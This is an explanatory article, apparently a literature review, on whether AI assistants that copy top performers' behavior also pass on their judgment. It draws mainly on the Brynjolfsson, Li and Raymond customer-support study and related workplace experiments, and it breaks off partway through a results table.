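# When AI assistance spreads top performers' behavior, does it spread their judgment too?

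## What is the difference between copying good behavior and having good judgment?

Some firms give their staff an AI assistant that suggests, during a task, what one of the firm's best people might say or do next. Developers train the assistant on records of past work, including that of top performers, the people whom the firm's own measures rank highest. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (*Generative AI at Work*, 2023) studied one such assistant among 5,172 customer support agents. Those who got it resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the newest and least skilled gained most. Something evidently passed from strong workers to weaker ones, but it could have been the strong workers' judgment or only the outward form of their work. The difference matters most when a case is unusual or the assistant is wrong.

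When a small-business owner writes to a software company's support line that she cannot log in, the agent has to work out which faults most often cause the problem and which fixes usually clear them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use this complaint to illustrate the job. Before naming a cause, a top agent might ask what message appears when the login fails and whether anyone else at the company can get in, instead of going straight to the obvious question about the caps lock key. Top agents often ask more questions before they settle on a diagnosis, according to the same study. This takes time at the start but makes them less likely to spend the chat on the wrong problem, and chats at this firm lasted 40 minutes on average.

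A novice could handle the same chat with an assistant whose training data included many conversations like the top agent's. The assistant suggests the same two questions, and the novice sends them word for word. A supervisor comparing the two transcripts could not tell which one was the novice's.

The novice has the right words but may not know the reason for them. The error message helps to distinguish a mistyped password from a locked account, and the question about colleagues helps to distinguish one person's trouble from an outage. An agent who understands this also knows when to skip the questions, for instance when the customer has already written that the whole office is locked out, and notices when an answer is odd. If the customer replies that she can get in from her phone but sees another company's invoices, the top agent drops the login problem and reports a possible security breach.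 The novice may carry on to the password reset unless the assistant suggests otherwise.

Behavior is the words, steps and choices that an observer can record when a worker handles a case. Judgment is the ability to choose well in a particular case, including an unusual one, and to recognize when a usual answer or a suggestion is wrong. The MIT labor economist David Autor, in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024), similarly distinguishes procedural expertise, which is following well-practiced steps, from expert judgment, which is adapting those steps to cases that vary. He imagines replacing the fuse box in his 19th-century house with the help of a YouTube video and realizing partway through that his fuse box differs slightly from the one in the video. He has copied every step so far, but he can't tell which differences matter, and he risks a shock or a fire whether he stops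 or continues.

Part of what the top agent knows is tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully state as rules. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier paper *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives the standard example of a cyclist who keeps her balance without being able to say how, and who may even have a wrong theory of it. It also notes that a textbook's list of symptoms is useless to a medical student who has not learned to apply it at the bedside. Tacit knowledge and judgment overlap but are not the same. Balancing on a bicycle is tacit but takes little judgment, and some of a support agent's judgment can be written down as simple rules, such as "ask before you diagnose".

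### How a model could pick up what no manual contains

Older software had trouble with tacit knowledge because a programmer had to write every rule down. In the 1980s engineers built "expert systems" from hundreds or thousands of if-then rules drawn from interviews with experts. These systems had limited commercial success, as Brynjolfsson and Li recount in *The Economics of Generative AI* (2024). Based on Polanyi's point, one reason may be that the interviews captured only what the experts could put into words.

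A large language model instead learns by predicting the next word in a vast amount of text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that the predictions improve. The model comes to associate "yellow" with "banana", an example from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, even though nobody wrote a rule linking the two words. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples from one setting. For a support assistant, the examples are the firm's own chats, labeled by whether the agent solved the problem, how long it took, and whether the agent was a top performer. People may also rank several draft replies, and more training then steers the model toward the kind they preferred. Given a half-finished chat, the assistant suggests a next line that resembles what successful agents wrote at that point.

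Economists saw this as a way around Polanyi's problem. If a top agent's know-how leaves traces in what the agent writes, a model can learn from them without anyone having to explain them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give the example of an email denying someone a raise. A model will write it in a professional, conciliatory tone, though no programmer defined that tone or specified when to use it. They reason that a model trained on many examples of good and bad work can learn what distinguishes them. Autor goes further, arguing that AI can itself engage in expert judgment because it learns by example and can depart from a script.

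Recent evidence supports the more modest of these claims. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave a language model conversations in which a schoolchild makes a math mistake, along with replies from novice tutors and expert teachers, and had it write out the steps the experts seemed to follow. People who had never tutored math then worked from those steps, and they came closer to the experts' scores than novices who worked from steps that expert tutors had described in interviews. So the model's steps included something the experts had left out. By the researchers' own analysis, the steps captured how the experts communicated their responses, which is a real part of tutoring and also the part that is easiest to see in a transcript.

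Polanyi's account partly supports both sides. He thought that skill passes from master to apprentice by example. Gulick, in *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*, quotes his remark that an apprentice who watches and emulates the master "unconsciously picks up the rules of the art", including rules the master could not state. A novice who sends a top agent's questions every day for months might learn this way. But Polanyi also held that no instruction fully defines a skill, so the pupil has to discover through intelligent effort something the teacher was unable to tell. An assistant lets a worker send the right line without making that effort. Some workers will make it anyway, but we can only find out how many by measuring.

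### Three places where judgment could sit

Suppose the support desk now handles unusual login cases well. The judgment behind this could be in the tool, in the worker, or only in the two working together.

*Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a worker's judgment can become part of an AI assistant. In its example, a support worker discards the assistant's draft and grants the customer an approved hardship exception. The system logs both the draft and the worker's reply. A quality team turns the reply into a model answer, and developers may use the pair to train the next assistant to prefer the reply. When the worker leaves, the firm still has an assistant that can propose such exceptions, but a new hire who sends one may not know why the customer qualified.

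If a novice has gained judgment from using the assistant, the assistant has in effect been a coach. The novice has asked the two login questions and read the answers often enough to know what the questions are for, and would ask them even if the tool were down.

The least obvious place to find good judgment is in the worker and the assistant as a pair. Perhaps the assistant supplies good questions that the worker would not have thought of, and the worker notices the remark about another company's invoices, to which the assistant offers only the usual password advice. Neither would have handled the chat well alone. Much then depends on how the person works. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) followed 20 professionals and found that experts more often broke the task into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically, while novices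 more often copied and pasted, handed the work over and checked the result superficially. Twenty people are too few to show how common these habits are, but the same assistant could plausibly form a good pair with one worker and only supply text to another. The study also found that the ways of working that preserved people's understanding tended to get less of the task done, so a firm that rewards completed tasks may discourage the habits that make the pair work well.

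The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that an outside aid can count as part of a person's thinking when the person relies on it routinely and trusts it by default. Their example is Otto, whose notebook serves as his memory. On that view, a novice with a dependable assistant has judgment, even though part of it is in the assistant. Ekelhart and colleagues point out that Otto owns his notebook, whereas an employer or a platform usually controls the assistant, so the worker can lose it overnight. Error is a more serious problem. If Otto's notebook has the wrong address, he goes to the wrong address. Likewise, a worker whose judgment is all in the tool will follow its mistakes, because the worker has nothing to check it against.

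In *When AI performs, what remains?*, Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) separately assess the person, the human–AI system and the organization, whose shared routines can outlast any one employee. They do so because joint performance can rise while people become less able to supervise or replace the AI system. A firm that measures only joint performance would miss this decline.

### Four tests

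Four tests, taken together, go some way toward locating the judgment.

| Test | What researchers measure | What passing shows | What passing leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted output | Speed and quality of everyday work with the tool | The pair does good work on common cases | Whether the worker added anything |
| Unusual cases | Work with the tool where the usual answer fails | The tool, the worker or the pair can adapt | Which of them did |
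| Detection of wrong advice | Whether the worker rejects bad suggestions and keeps good ones | The worker has some judgment apart from the tool | Whether the worker could find the right answer alone |
| Later unassisted performance | The same worker's results without the tool, after a delay | The worker has learned something that lasts | Whether that is judgment or a stock of remembered answers |

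Workers' output with AI assistance is the easiest evidence to collect, since firms already track it, but it is also the weakest evidence about the workers themselves. Someone who forwarded every suggestion unread would still produce good output if the suggestions were good.

A correct answer to an unusual case may not show judgment. A fault that a novice meets once a year may appear hundreds of times in the firm's records, and a correct answer then shows only that the records are large. Changing the answer to suit the customer doesn't prove that a human was thinking either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe a customer who cannot track employees' hours during business trips. If she has the premium version of the software, the agent must find what is broken, but if she has the standard version, she needs to upgrade to get the feature. An AI assistant can get this right from a remark earlier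 in the chat. A stricter test uses cases unlike those in the records.

A test of how well workers detect bad advice has to count both the bad advice they accept and the good advice they reject, because a worker who rejected everything would catch all the bad advice. Radiologists made both kinds of error in an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, which Autor describes. They often overrode the AI when its predictions were confident, and often deferred to it when its predictions were uncertain and their own were better. Expertise in a subject therefore does not by itself make someone good at judging a machine's advice about it.

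The timing of a test of unassisted performance affects how to interpret the results. Riva and colleagues caution that a drop right after researchers remove the tool may reflect lost motivation or the change in conditions. The choice of cases also matters, since a worker can answer familiar questions from memory.

A board-game experiment suggests that good work with AI help may not predict good work without it, so firms may still need to measure unassisted work, which is harder. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), players with AI help finished a round holding an average of 27.26 of 64 discs, against 21.52 for players without it. In later rounds without help, they had no reliable advantage. Among 97 players, those who did better with the AI tended to do somewhat worse without it (a correlation of −0.307, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect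 reversal). This does not prove that the help did harm, since weaker players may have relied on it more, but the assisted score was a poor measure of what a player could do alone. Players' ratings of themselves were also a poor measure, since those who had used AI rated their own success higher after the unassisted round than the others did.

Studies of these tests use different scales, such as chats per hour or quiz marks, so researchers usually compare results using the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out scores are. They divide the difference between two groups' averages by the SD of the scores. Riva and colleagues report an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software developers learned a new programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without, and then took a quiz. The average score was about 50% with the assistant and 67% without. The 17-point gap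 was 0.74 SD, so one SD was roughly 23 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average developer without AI did better than about three-quarters of those who had it.

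## How did one assistant pass top agents' habits to new agents?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied the support desk of a Fortune 500 company that sells business software to small and medium-sized American firms. A second company built the assistant, and the researchers combined both companies' records, which cover about three million chats between September 2019 and June 2021. The final version of the study appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025, but the assistant used GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, and most of the agents who got it did so in the fall of 2020 and the winter of 2021. Firms can now buy assistants with far more capable models, so the study is a poor guide to how good the suggestions would be today, though it is a better guide to what happens when a firm turns its best agents' chats into suggestions for everyone else.

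In the study, 89% of the agents worked outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines, either for the software company or for an outsourcing firm. Each chat went to whichever agent was free, so strong agents did not get a harder mix of cases, which makes agents' results easier to compare. The company tracked how long chats took, what share of problems each agent resolved, and whether customers said they would recommend the agent. Managers estimated that bonuses for hitting targets on such measures made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay. They also coached each agent once a week, but they could review only a few chats and often just pointed out a weak result, such as a long average chat time, without explaining how to handle problems better.

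### What the assistant suggested, and when it stayed silent

The developers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the labeled chats, weighting them so that a top performer's chat shifted the model's predictions more than an ordinary chat did. This helps the model pick up habits that are hard to measure, such as how to calm an angry customer. A further round of training steered the model toward replies that showed empathy or supplied the right technical documents, and away from unprofessional language and invented facts.

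During a chat, the assistant showed the agent, but not the customer, suggested replies and links to pages of the company's internal documentation. The agent could send a suggested reply, edit it or ignore it. In a sample chat that Brynjolfsson and colleagues reproduce, the assistant suggests "Happy to help you get this fixed asap", a phrase the model had learned to associate with good outcomes. That reply is polite but doesn't diagnose the problem, whereas a link to the right page can give a novice most of what they need to solve it.

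The assistant made no suggestion when the developers had too little data on a topic. On a normal day, 30% to 40% of chats had no suggestions. This was sensible design, because suggestions based on the least data would have been the most likely to be wrong. But it also removed many of the chances agents would have had to catch a mistake, which limits what the study can show about their judgment.

### Separating the tool's effect from everything else

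Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 problems per hour on average, and agents who never got it resolved 1.7. Part of this difference did not come from the tool. The agents who got it were already resolving 2.0 problems per hour before they had it, and they gained experience in the meantime.

The gradual rollout gave the researchers a fairer comparison because two colleagues doing the same job could get the assistant at quite different times. Agents could use it only after a three-hour online training session, and just two people taught all the sessions. Managers sent members of the same team to different sessions so that enough agents stayed available to customers. The company had also capped the number of users to save money, so some agents got access only when an existing user left. On average, the share of a team's active agents with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% in January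 2021.

The method that makes use of this is called difference-in-differences. Suppose an agent resolves 2.0 problems per hour in November without the assistant and 2.6 in December with it. Colleagues with similar experience who lack the tool in both months go from 2.0 to 2.3, perhaps because December's problems are easier. The agent improved by 0.6, but 0.3 of that would probably have happened anyway, which leaves 0.3 for the tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues make this comparison for all agents and months at once with the equation

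yᵢₜ = δₜ + αᵢ + βAIᵢₜ + γXᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

- yᵢₜ is the result for agent *i* in month *t*, usually problems resolved per hour.
- δₜ is an adjustment for each calendar month. It removes whatever affected the whole desk at once, such as tax season.
- αᵢ is an adjustment for each agent. It removes lasting differences between people, so the comparison is between an agent and her own earlier record.
- AIᵢₜ is 1 if the agent has the assistant that month and 0 if not. β is the average change that comes with having it, and is the number the researchers want.
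- γXᵢₜ adjusts for how many months the agent has been in the job, since new agents improve quickly with or without AI.
- εᵢₜ is whatever remains, such as a run of unusually difficult customers.

When the researchers adjust only for the month and the agent's location, β is 0.47 problems per hour. It falls to 0.37 when they adjust for the individual agent and to 0.30 when they also adjust for time in the job. Agents averaged 1.97 problems per hour before they got the tool, so 0.30 is a 15% increase. An earlier version, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues released in 2023, put the gain at 14% overall and 34% for novice and low-skilled workers, and people cite both sets of figures.

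The method assumes that agents with and without the tool would otherwise have improved at the same pace. This would be false if managers gave early access to the agents they expected to improve fastest. To guard against that, the researchers redid the analysis using the date when the first person on an agent's team got access, since a manager's opinion of one agent should have little influence on that date. The estimate rose to 0.55. Several newer versions of difference-in-differences, which are more reliable when the effect varies over time or between groups, gave estimates from 0.22 to 0.58. A small randomized trial also took place in August 2020, but the researchers could not identify its control group. They instead compared the 22 agents who got the tool with other agents who did not yet have it, and found a gain of 0.20. All these estimates are positive, so the tool very probably raised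 output, but the size of the gain is less certain than the 15% figure suggests.

Most of the average gain came from speed. Before the tool, agents handled about 2.4 chats per hour and resolved 82% of them, which gives the 1.97 problems resolved per hour. With the tool, they handled 0.37 more chats per hour because chats were 3.7 minutes shorter and agents handled more of them at once. If they still resolved 82%, the extra chats alone would add about 0.30 resolved problems per hour, which is the whole average gain. In the main estimates, the share of problems resolved rose by 1.3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance, and customer satisfaction hardly changed. The analysis by team dates is an exception, showing a 7.4-point rise in the share resolved.

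### Weaker agents gained, and the best agents slipped

Agents differed widely around the average. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured skill by ranking agents against others at the same employer on speed, share of problems resolved and customer satisfaction. They averaged the three ranks over the previous three months and divided agents into fifths. In a separate analysis, they grouped agents by time in the job. They adjusted each analysis for the other factor.

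| Skill before the tool | Change in problems resolved per hour | Time in the job before the tool | Change in problems resolved per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | +0.53 | Less than 1 month | +0.71 |
| Second fifth | +0.32 | 1–2 months | +0.39 |
| Middle fifth | +0.30 | 3–6 months | +0.36 |
| Fourth fifth | +0.26 | 7–12 months | +0.34 |
| Top fifth | +0.02 | More than 12 months | +0.03 |

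The lowest fifth of agents gained 36%, while the effects on the top fifth and on agents with more than a year in the job were too small to distinguish from zero. This narrowing of the measured gap between stronger and weaker workers is called skill compression. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the tool showed weaker agents what stronger ones do, but mostly suggested to the best agents what they already did. A gap can also narrow for other reasons, such as top agents having little room to improve.

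Weaker agents got faster, and they also had the largest improvements in the share of problems resolved and in customer satisfaction. The newest agents improved on both measures as well. These improvements are better evidence of good choices than speed is, because an agent can end a chat quickly by giving a useless answer. But the agents were working with the tool, so the results don't show how much of the choosing the novices did themselves.

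Among the top fifth of agents, the share of problems resolved and customer satisfaction both fell by small but statistically significant amounts. The most experienced agents had similar declines. The researchers say the tool's suggestions may have distracted these agents, or the agents may have found it easier to send an adequate suggestion than to write a better reply. Bonuses may have added to the temptation, since they rewarded chats per hour as well as problems resolved. If these agents sometimes sent the tool's answer even though they had shown they could write a better one, that counts against the idea that people with good judgment will overrule a tool when they can do better.

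Part of the decline could be mean reversion. An agent who lands in the top fifth has usually had some good luck in the preceding months, and luck tends not to last. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this by plotting problems resolved per hour for strong, middling and weak agents before and after the tool arrived. Output rose in all three groups, whereas mean reversion would have lowered the strong group's output. This is reassuring about the output gains, but they did not plot the two quality measures that fell, and high scores on those measures had helped put agents in the top fifth. The finding that the best agents got slightly worse is therefore less secure than the finding that the weakest got much better.

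New agents started at about 1.8 resolved problems per hour. Those who never had the assistant took eight to ten months to reach 2.5, while those who had it from the start reached 2.5 in two months and passed 3 after five months. On many of the measures, agents with the assistant and two months in the job did at least as well as agents without it who had worked there for more than six months, which the company considered "very experienced".

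A third group started without the assistant and got it in their fifth month. They improved at the same slow rate as the agents who never had it, then improved faster once they had it. This makes it less likely that the company gave the tool to faster learners. But the curves are unadjusted averages of whoever was working at the time. New agents with the tool also seem to have been less likely to quit, so the groups may have ended up with different kinds of people.

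Economists usually call a chart like this a learning curve. Brynjolfsson and colleagues called theirs an "experience curve" because they could not tell whether the agents were learning or just following recommendations. Either would produce the same curve while the tool is running and its suggestions are good.

### Following suggestions is not the same as choosing among them

Adherence is the share of an assistant's suggestions that a worker adopts, either by copying them or by typing something very similar. It averaged 38%, counting only messages for which the assistant made a suggestion, and the middle half of the monthly averages ran from 23% to 50%. Agents ignored most suggestions, which could be a sign of judgment, since a careful agent would reject suggestions that were wrong or irrelevant.

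It could equally be a sign of habit or haste, and the study can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't record whether agents rejected the right suggestions. If 70 of 100 suggestions are good and 30 are bad, an agent who adopts 38 good ones and no bad ones has the same 38% adherence as an agent who adopts 8 good ones and all 30 bad ones. Yet the first agent is much better at spotting bad advice, while the second could harm customers by following it. To tell them apart, someone would have to grade each suggestion, including those the agents turned down.

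Brynjolfsson and colleagues show that agents who followed more suggestions gained more. They divided agents into fifths by how closely they followed suggestions in the first month. Output rose by about 10% in the fifth that followed the fewest and by nearly 25% in the fifth that followed the most. If the extra gain came from following suggestions, the suggestions must have been good on average. But nobody assigned agents to follow more or fewer suggestions, so those who followed the most may have had the most to gain or may have been improving for other reasons.

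Agents' behavior in later months is weak evidence that the assistant was useful even to the skeptics, who otherwise should have kept ignoring it. The third of agents with the lowest adherence started below 20% and raised their rate by more than half within five months. Agents with over a year in the job started at 30%, compared with 37% for those with less than three months, and the two groups converged over the same period. The researchers read this as a sign that agents came to value the suggestions.

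The top agents' results make that reading harder to accept in full. Their adherence rose as fast as everyone else's, although the tool brought them no measurable gain in output and their quality slipped. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore raise the possibility of over-reliance, meaning that people follow AI advice when it is wrong and they could have done better. The evidence is indirect because the researchers did not compare the top agents' replies with the tool's suggestions in individual chats. Growing trust in a useful tool would look the same in these data as growing reluctance to think for oneself. Such reluctance would also affect later versions of the tool, which learn from the same agents' chats.

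### Weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones

The researchers also compared what agents wrote. Counting particular phrases would have missed much of a top agent's style, so they used a language model to convert the text of each conversation into a long list of numbers. The numbers work like map coordinates, and texts with a similar meaning or style end up near each other. For two such lists *a* and *b*, the similarity score is

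cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results. The bottom divides this sum by the lists' lengths as vectors, so that only their direction affects the score. A score of 1 means the texts have the same meaning, and 0 means they are unrelated. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give the example of "Can you help me with logging in?" and "Why is my login not working?", which score 0.68.

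Without the assistant, the text of agents in the top and bottom fifths had an average similarity of 0.55, which was stable over time. Among agents with the assistant, it rose to 0.61. A top agent's own chats from before and after the tool arrived had an average similarity of only 0.67, because customers and problems vary. Measured against 0.67 rather than 1, the gap between strong and weak agents closed by about half. Weaker agents' writing also changed more than top agents' writing, so most of the movement seems to have been toward the top agents.

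This is the study's most direct evidence that behavior spread, but it is weak evidence about judgment. Some of the convergence is automatic, because two agents who paste the same suggestion send the same sentence. The score also doesn't measure whether a sentence suited the case. A novice who asks about the error message would score as more like a top agent even if the customer had already quoted it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' own reason for calling the analysis "only suggestive" is that the topics customers raise also affect the text.

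One habit the assistant spread was writing good English. The researchers had another language model, Google's Gemini, rate agents' writing from 1 to 5 on how easy it was to understand and how much it read like a native speaker's American English. Both ratings started at about 4.5 and rose by about a quarter of a point with the assistant. Agents in the Philippines improved more than those in the United States. Better English helps both customers and agents, and a worker can get the full benefit by copying.

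In response, customers' messages became more positive by about half a standard deviation, and their requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter. The researchers treat fewer requests as a sign of greater confidence in the agent. Weaker agents may have earned that confidence, because they were also resolving more problems. But asking for a manager is also one of the few checks on an agent who is getting something wrong, and customers with no technical knowledge have to judge agents largely by how they sound. If the assistant makes every agent sound competent, customers may become worse at noticing which ones are not. The study did not measure how often that happened.

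### The tool helped most with moderately rare problems

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had Gemini sort the chats by topic and found that the assistant shortened chats most on fairly uncommon topics, even though a model has more examples of common problems to learn from. Half of all chats were about either payroll and taxes or account access, and these became about 10% shorter. The reduction was 14% for a group of nine less common topics that together made up 15% of chats, and 11% for the rarest topics, which made up the last 10%.

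The researchers' explanation is that the assistant helps most where it can supply knowledge the agent lacks. Even a novice can handle a common request such as a password reset. Few agents have much experience of less common topics, but the model's training data still contain plenty of examples. On the rarest topics, the model may have too few examples as well. A further comparison supports this explanation: after controlling for how common a topic was across the whole desk, the assistant shortened chats by 15% on the topics a particular agent had met least often and by 10% on those the agent knew best.

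This is only weak evidence that agents with the tool could handle unusual cases, which is one of the four tests. The nine "moderately rare" topics share 15% of three million chats, an average of about 50,000 each, so they are far from unusual. Sorting chats by topic also can't pick out a case like the customer who logs in and finds another company's invoices. That case would probably count as account access, one of the most common topics, and only a detail within the chat makes it unusual.

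The measure here is also how long the chat took. Agents on this desk sometimes handled questions about international tax treaties or wage deductions for child support, and a quick answer to such a question may still be wrong. The topic labels are rough, too. When three people sorted a sample of 100 chats into the same categories, all three agreed on only 30.

The company's product and its customers' questions were fairly stable during the study, which suits a model trained on old chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that where products change quickly, an assistant could spread outdated practices. Agents would then need to notice that the usual answer was no longer correct, and this setting gave them few chances to show whether they would.

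### What happened when the assistant went down

The best evidence that agents learned something comes from software failures. On September 10, 2020, an engineer testing how much traffic the system could handle crashed it, and almost no chats received suggestions. Other outages lasted from a few minutes to a few hours. Agents who were used to the assistant suddenly had to work without it, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could check whether they fell back to their old pace.

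On the whole, agents learned from the assistant rather than only copying it. During outages, agents who had used it finished chats 15% to 25% faster than before they got it. If they had only been copying, their speed should have dropped back to its earlier level when the assistant went down. The benefit seemed to grow with use. Agents who lost the tool a month after getting it were not much faster than before, while those who lost it after three months were.

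The gains appeared only among agents who had followed suggestions closely in their first month. The third of agents with the lowest initial adherence showed no consistent improvement during outages, no matter how long they had used the tool. The researchers' explanation is that only agents who try a suggestion see how the customer reacts to it. An agent who would never have thought to pause and recap the conversation might discover this way that customers like it. On this account, the assistant was a kind of coach that gave specific advice during a chat, which managers could not do in their weekly meetings.

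This result would matter a lot for the question of judgment if it were solid, but the data are noisy. Outages were rare, and they may have happened when customers had different problems. The size of the effect also suggests that something besides learning is involved. The assistant shortened chats by about four minutes when it was working, but in several of the later weeks, the estimated reduction during outages is around eight minutes. Chats during outages were probably easier or shorter for some other reason, since the assistant is unlikely to have helped agents more when it was off. Some agents who had logged in before a crash also kept their suggestions, so some chats during outages may have been assisted.

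The week-by-week estimates raise two further doubts. In the outage comparison, chats by the agents who followed suggestions closely were already getting shorter before those agents had the tool. Their chats were about four minutes longer six weeks before they got it than in the final week before, and by two weeks before, the difference was under a minute. These agents may have been improving anyway, though that trend could explain only part of the later gain, which reaches nine minutes in some weeks. The gain also does not grow steadily. For all agents together, it is largest between the sixth and ninth weeks and then shrinks, and by the twelfth week it is only two minutes and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

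Even a clean result would not show what the agents had learned. The company recorded the length of every chat but calculated each agent's share of problems resolved only once a month, so the researchers could not see whether agents solved more or fewer problems during an hour-long outage. An agent might finish sooner because she has memorized twenty useful sentences, because she now knows where the documentation is, or because she has learned to tell a locked account from a mistyped password. Only the last is a clear case of judgment. She might also finish sooner because she has got used to offering the usual fix without checking that it applies, and researchers who could measure only the length of the chat would count that as learning too.

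## Do assistants narrow skill gaps in other jobs, and why?

The support desk was a single workplace, and its assistant had learned partly from the desk's own best agents. Weaker workers have also caught up with stronger ones in experiments on writing, programming and product development, where the assistant was usually a general tool not trained on the firm's top performers. Skill gaps therefore often seem to narrow when people work with AI, but a narrower gap alone is not evidence that top performers' know-how has spread. In some experiments weaker workers did not catch up, and among small-business owners in Kenya the weaker ones fell further behind.

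### Narrower gaps with general tools

In 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang published an experiment in which 444 college-educated professionals did writing tasks with or without ChatGPT. ChatGPT raised writing quality by about 0.45 SD and cut the time taken by about 0.83 SD, according to the summary in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026). If quality scores followed a bell curve, the average writer with ChatGPT did better than about two-thirds of those without it. People whose writing was weaker beforehand gained more, as did weaker consultants in a later experiment at Boston Consulting Group. ChatGPT had no special access to the work of the best writers in the participants' offices, so it could hardly have passed on those writers' particular habits.

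Programmers are a harder test, because they work on long projects with real consequences. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes three experiments at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The tool was GitHub Copilot, which in 2022 and 2023 suggested the next piece of code as a developer typed. It had learned from a large amount of public code on GitHub, where programmers store and share their work. At Microsoft and Accenture, a random group of developers could use Copilot months before the rest. At the manufacturer, everyone got access within a few weeks, in random order.

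Many developers ignored the offer of Copilot. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those with access signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminders raised the figure to 42.5%. Because developers who chose to use Copilot probably differed from those who didn't, the researchers compared everyone who had the offer with everyone who did not. They then scaled up the difference to estimate the effect on those who used Copilot because of the offer. For example, if the group with the offer completed 5% more tasks, and the offer had led a fifth of them to use Copilot, the gain among those users would be 5% ÷ 0.2, or 25%.

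Across the 4,867 developers, Copilot raised the number of tasks completed each week by 26%, with a plausible range of about 6% to 46%. A task is a "pull request", a set of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review. The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was clearly different from zero.

The evidence that Copilot narrowed the gap comes only from Microsoft and is weaker than the evidence that it raised output. Newer employees completed 39% more tasks with it, and longer-serving ones 13% more. The gains were 40% for junior developers and 7% for senior ones, and 33% for developers who had been less productive before the experiment and 24% for those who had been more productive. None of these differences is statistically significant, though they become so when Cui and colleagues compare everyone who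 was offered Copilot, whether or not they used it. But newer employees were also more likely to adopt it (82% against 72% by the end), so the gap may have narrowed partly because fewer experienced developers used it.

Pull requests measure how much work developers did, and the evidence on the quality of that work is mixed. At Microsoft, reviewers approved code about 10% more often after its author adopted Copilot. But at Accenture, developers' attempts to compile their code (turn it into a program that can run) succeeded less often.

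In a product development experiment at Procter & Gamble, people who rarely did the work caught up with people who did it regularly. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, had 776 of the company's professionals spend a day on real problems from their own business units, such as new products or packaging. They randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of the time. Each pair had one commercial specialist and one research and development specialist. Graders who did not know who had used AI scored the proposals from 1 to 10. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 SD higher, individuals with AI 0.37 SD, and pairs with AI 0.39 SD.

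Employees for whom product development was not a core part of the job did poorly working alone without AI. With it, they did about as well as pairs that included someone who did such work regularly. Without AI, R&D staff tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones, but with it the two groups' ideas were about equally technical. Training for the tool consisted of a one-hour lesson and a list of recommended prompts, so the missing expertise seems to have come largely from GPT-4's general knowledge. Participants also submitted much longer proposals with AI, which may have impressed the graders.

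AI substituted less clearly for a colleague in producing outstanding ideas. About 6% of people working alone without AI produced a proposal ranked in the top tenth. The share was about 9 percentage points higher for pairs with AI, but the increase for individuals with AI was too small to distinguish from chance.

### An education gap that mostly closed

People doing the same job in the same firm have already passed the same hiring process, so studies inside firms miss some of the widest differences in skill. Cruces and colleagues therefore ran an online experiment with 1,174 adults in Argentina in late 2025. Participants counted as more educated if they had completed more than half of a degree or similar course after high school, and as less educated otherwise. Everyone received an email from a fictional boss about a business problem, along with several sources of information, and had to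 reply with a diagnosis and a solution. About half, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI.

Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 SD higher. With AI, the less educated group improved by 1.242 SD and the more educated group by 0.834 SD, which cut the gap by about three-quarters, to 0.139 SD. Less educated people with the assistant also did far better than more educated people without it. In the chat records, more educated people wrote more detailed prompts and organized their work with the assistant somewhat better, which may explain why a gap remained.

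Immediately afterward, everyone answered questions without AI, explaining the root cause of the problem to the boss and recalling some of the facts. Less educated people who had used AI scored 0.171 SD higher than those who had not, so using it had not harmed them and may have taught them a little. But they still scored 0.200 SD below more educated people who had used it. This gap can't be compared directly with the 0.139 SD gap when people had the assistant, because the two tests measured different things. AI had a large effect on the work people handed in and a small one on what they could explain afterward.

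The small gain is only weak evidence of better judgment, because the questions were about the same problem and people could have answered from memory. Effort also seems to have mattered. People who used the assistant heavily wrote good replies even when they put in little work themselves, but they did substantially better in the follow-up only if they had also engaged with the task. They chose their own level of effort, though, so motivation may explain some of this difference.

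### When outsiders could not catch up

In an experiment at IG Group, a British financial technology firm, the AI assistant closed one skill gap but not another. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could help people do work from another occupation. The task was to plan and then write an article for the company's website, which IG's web analysts did regularly. Marketing specialists knew the purpose of such articles but did not usually write them, and the software developers and data scientists had no background in marketing or writing. Some people in each group had IG's own AI tools and others did not.

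Company raters scored the results from 1 to 5. The table combines group sizes from Rand's *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (2026) with average scores from Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026).

| Group | People | Plan without AI | Plan with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 12 | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
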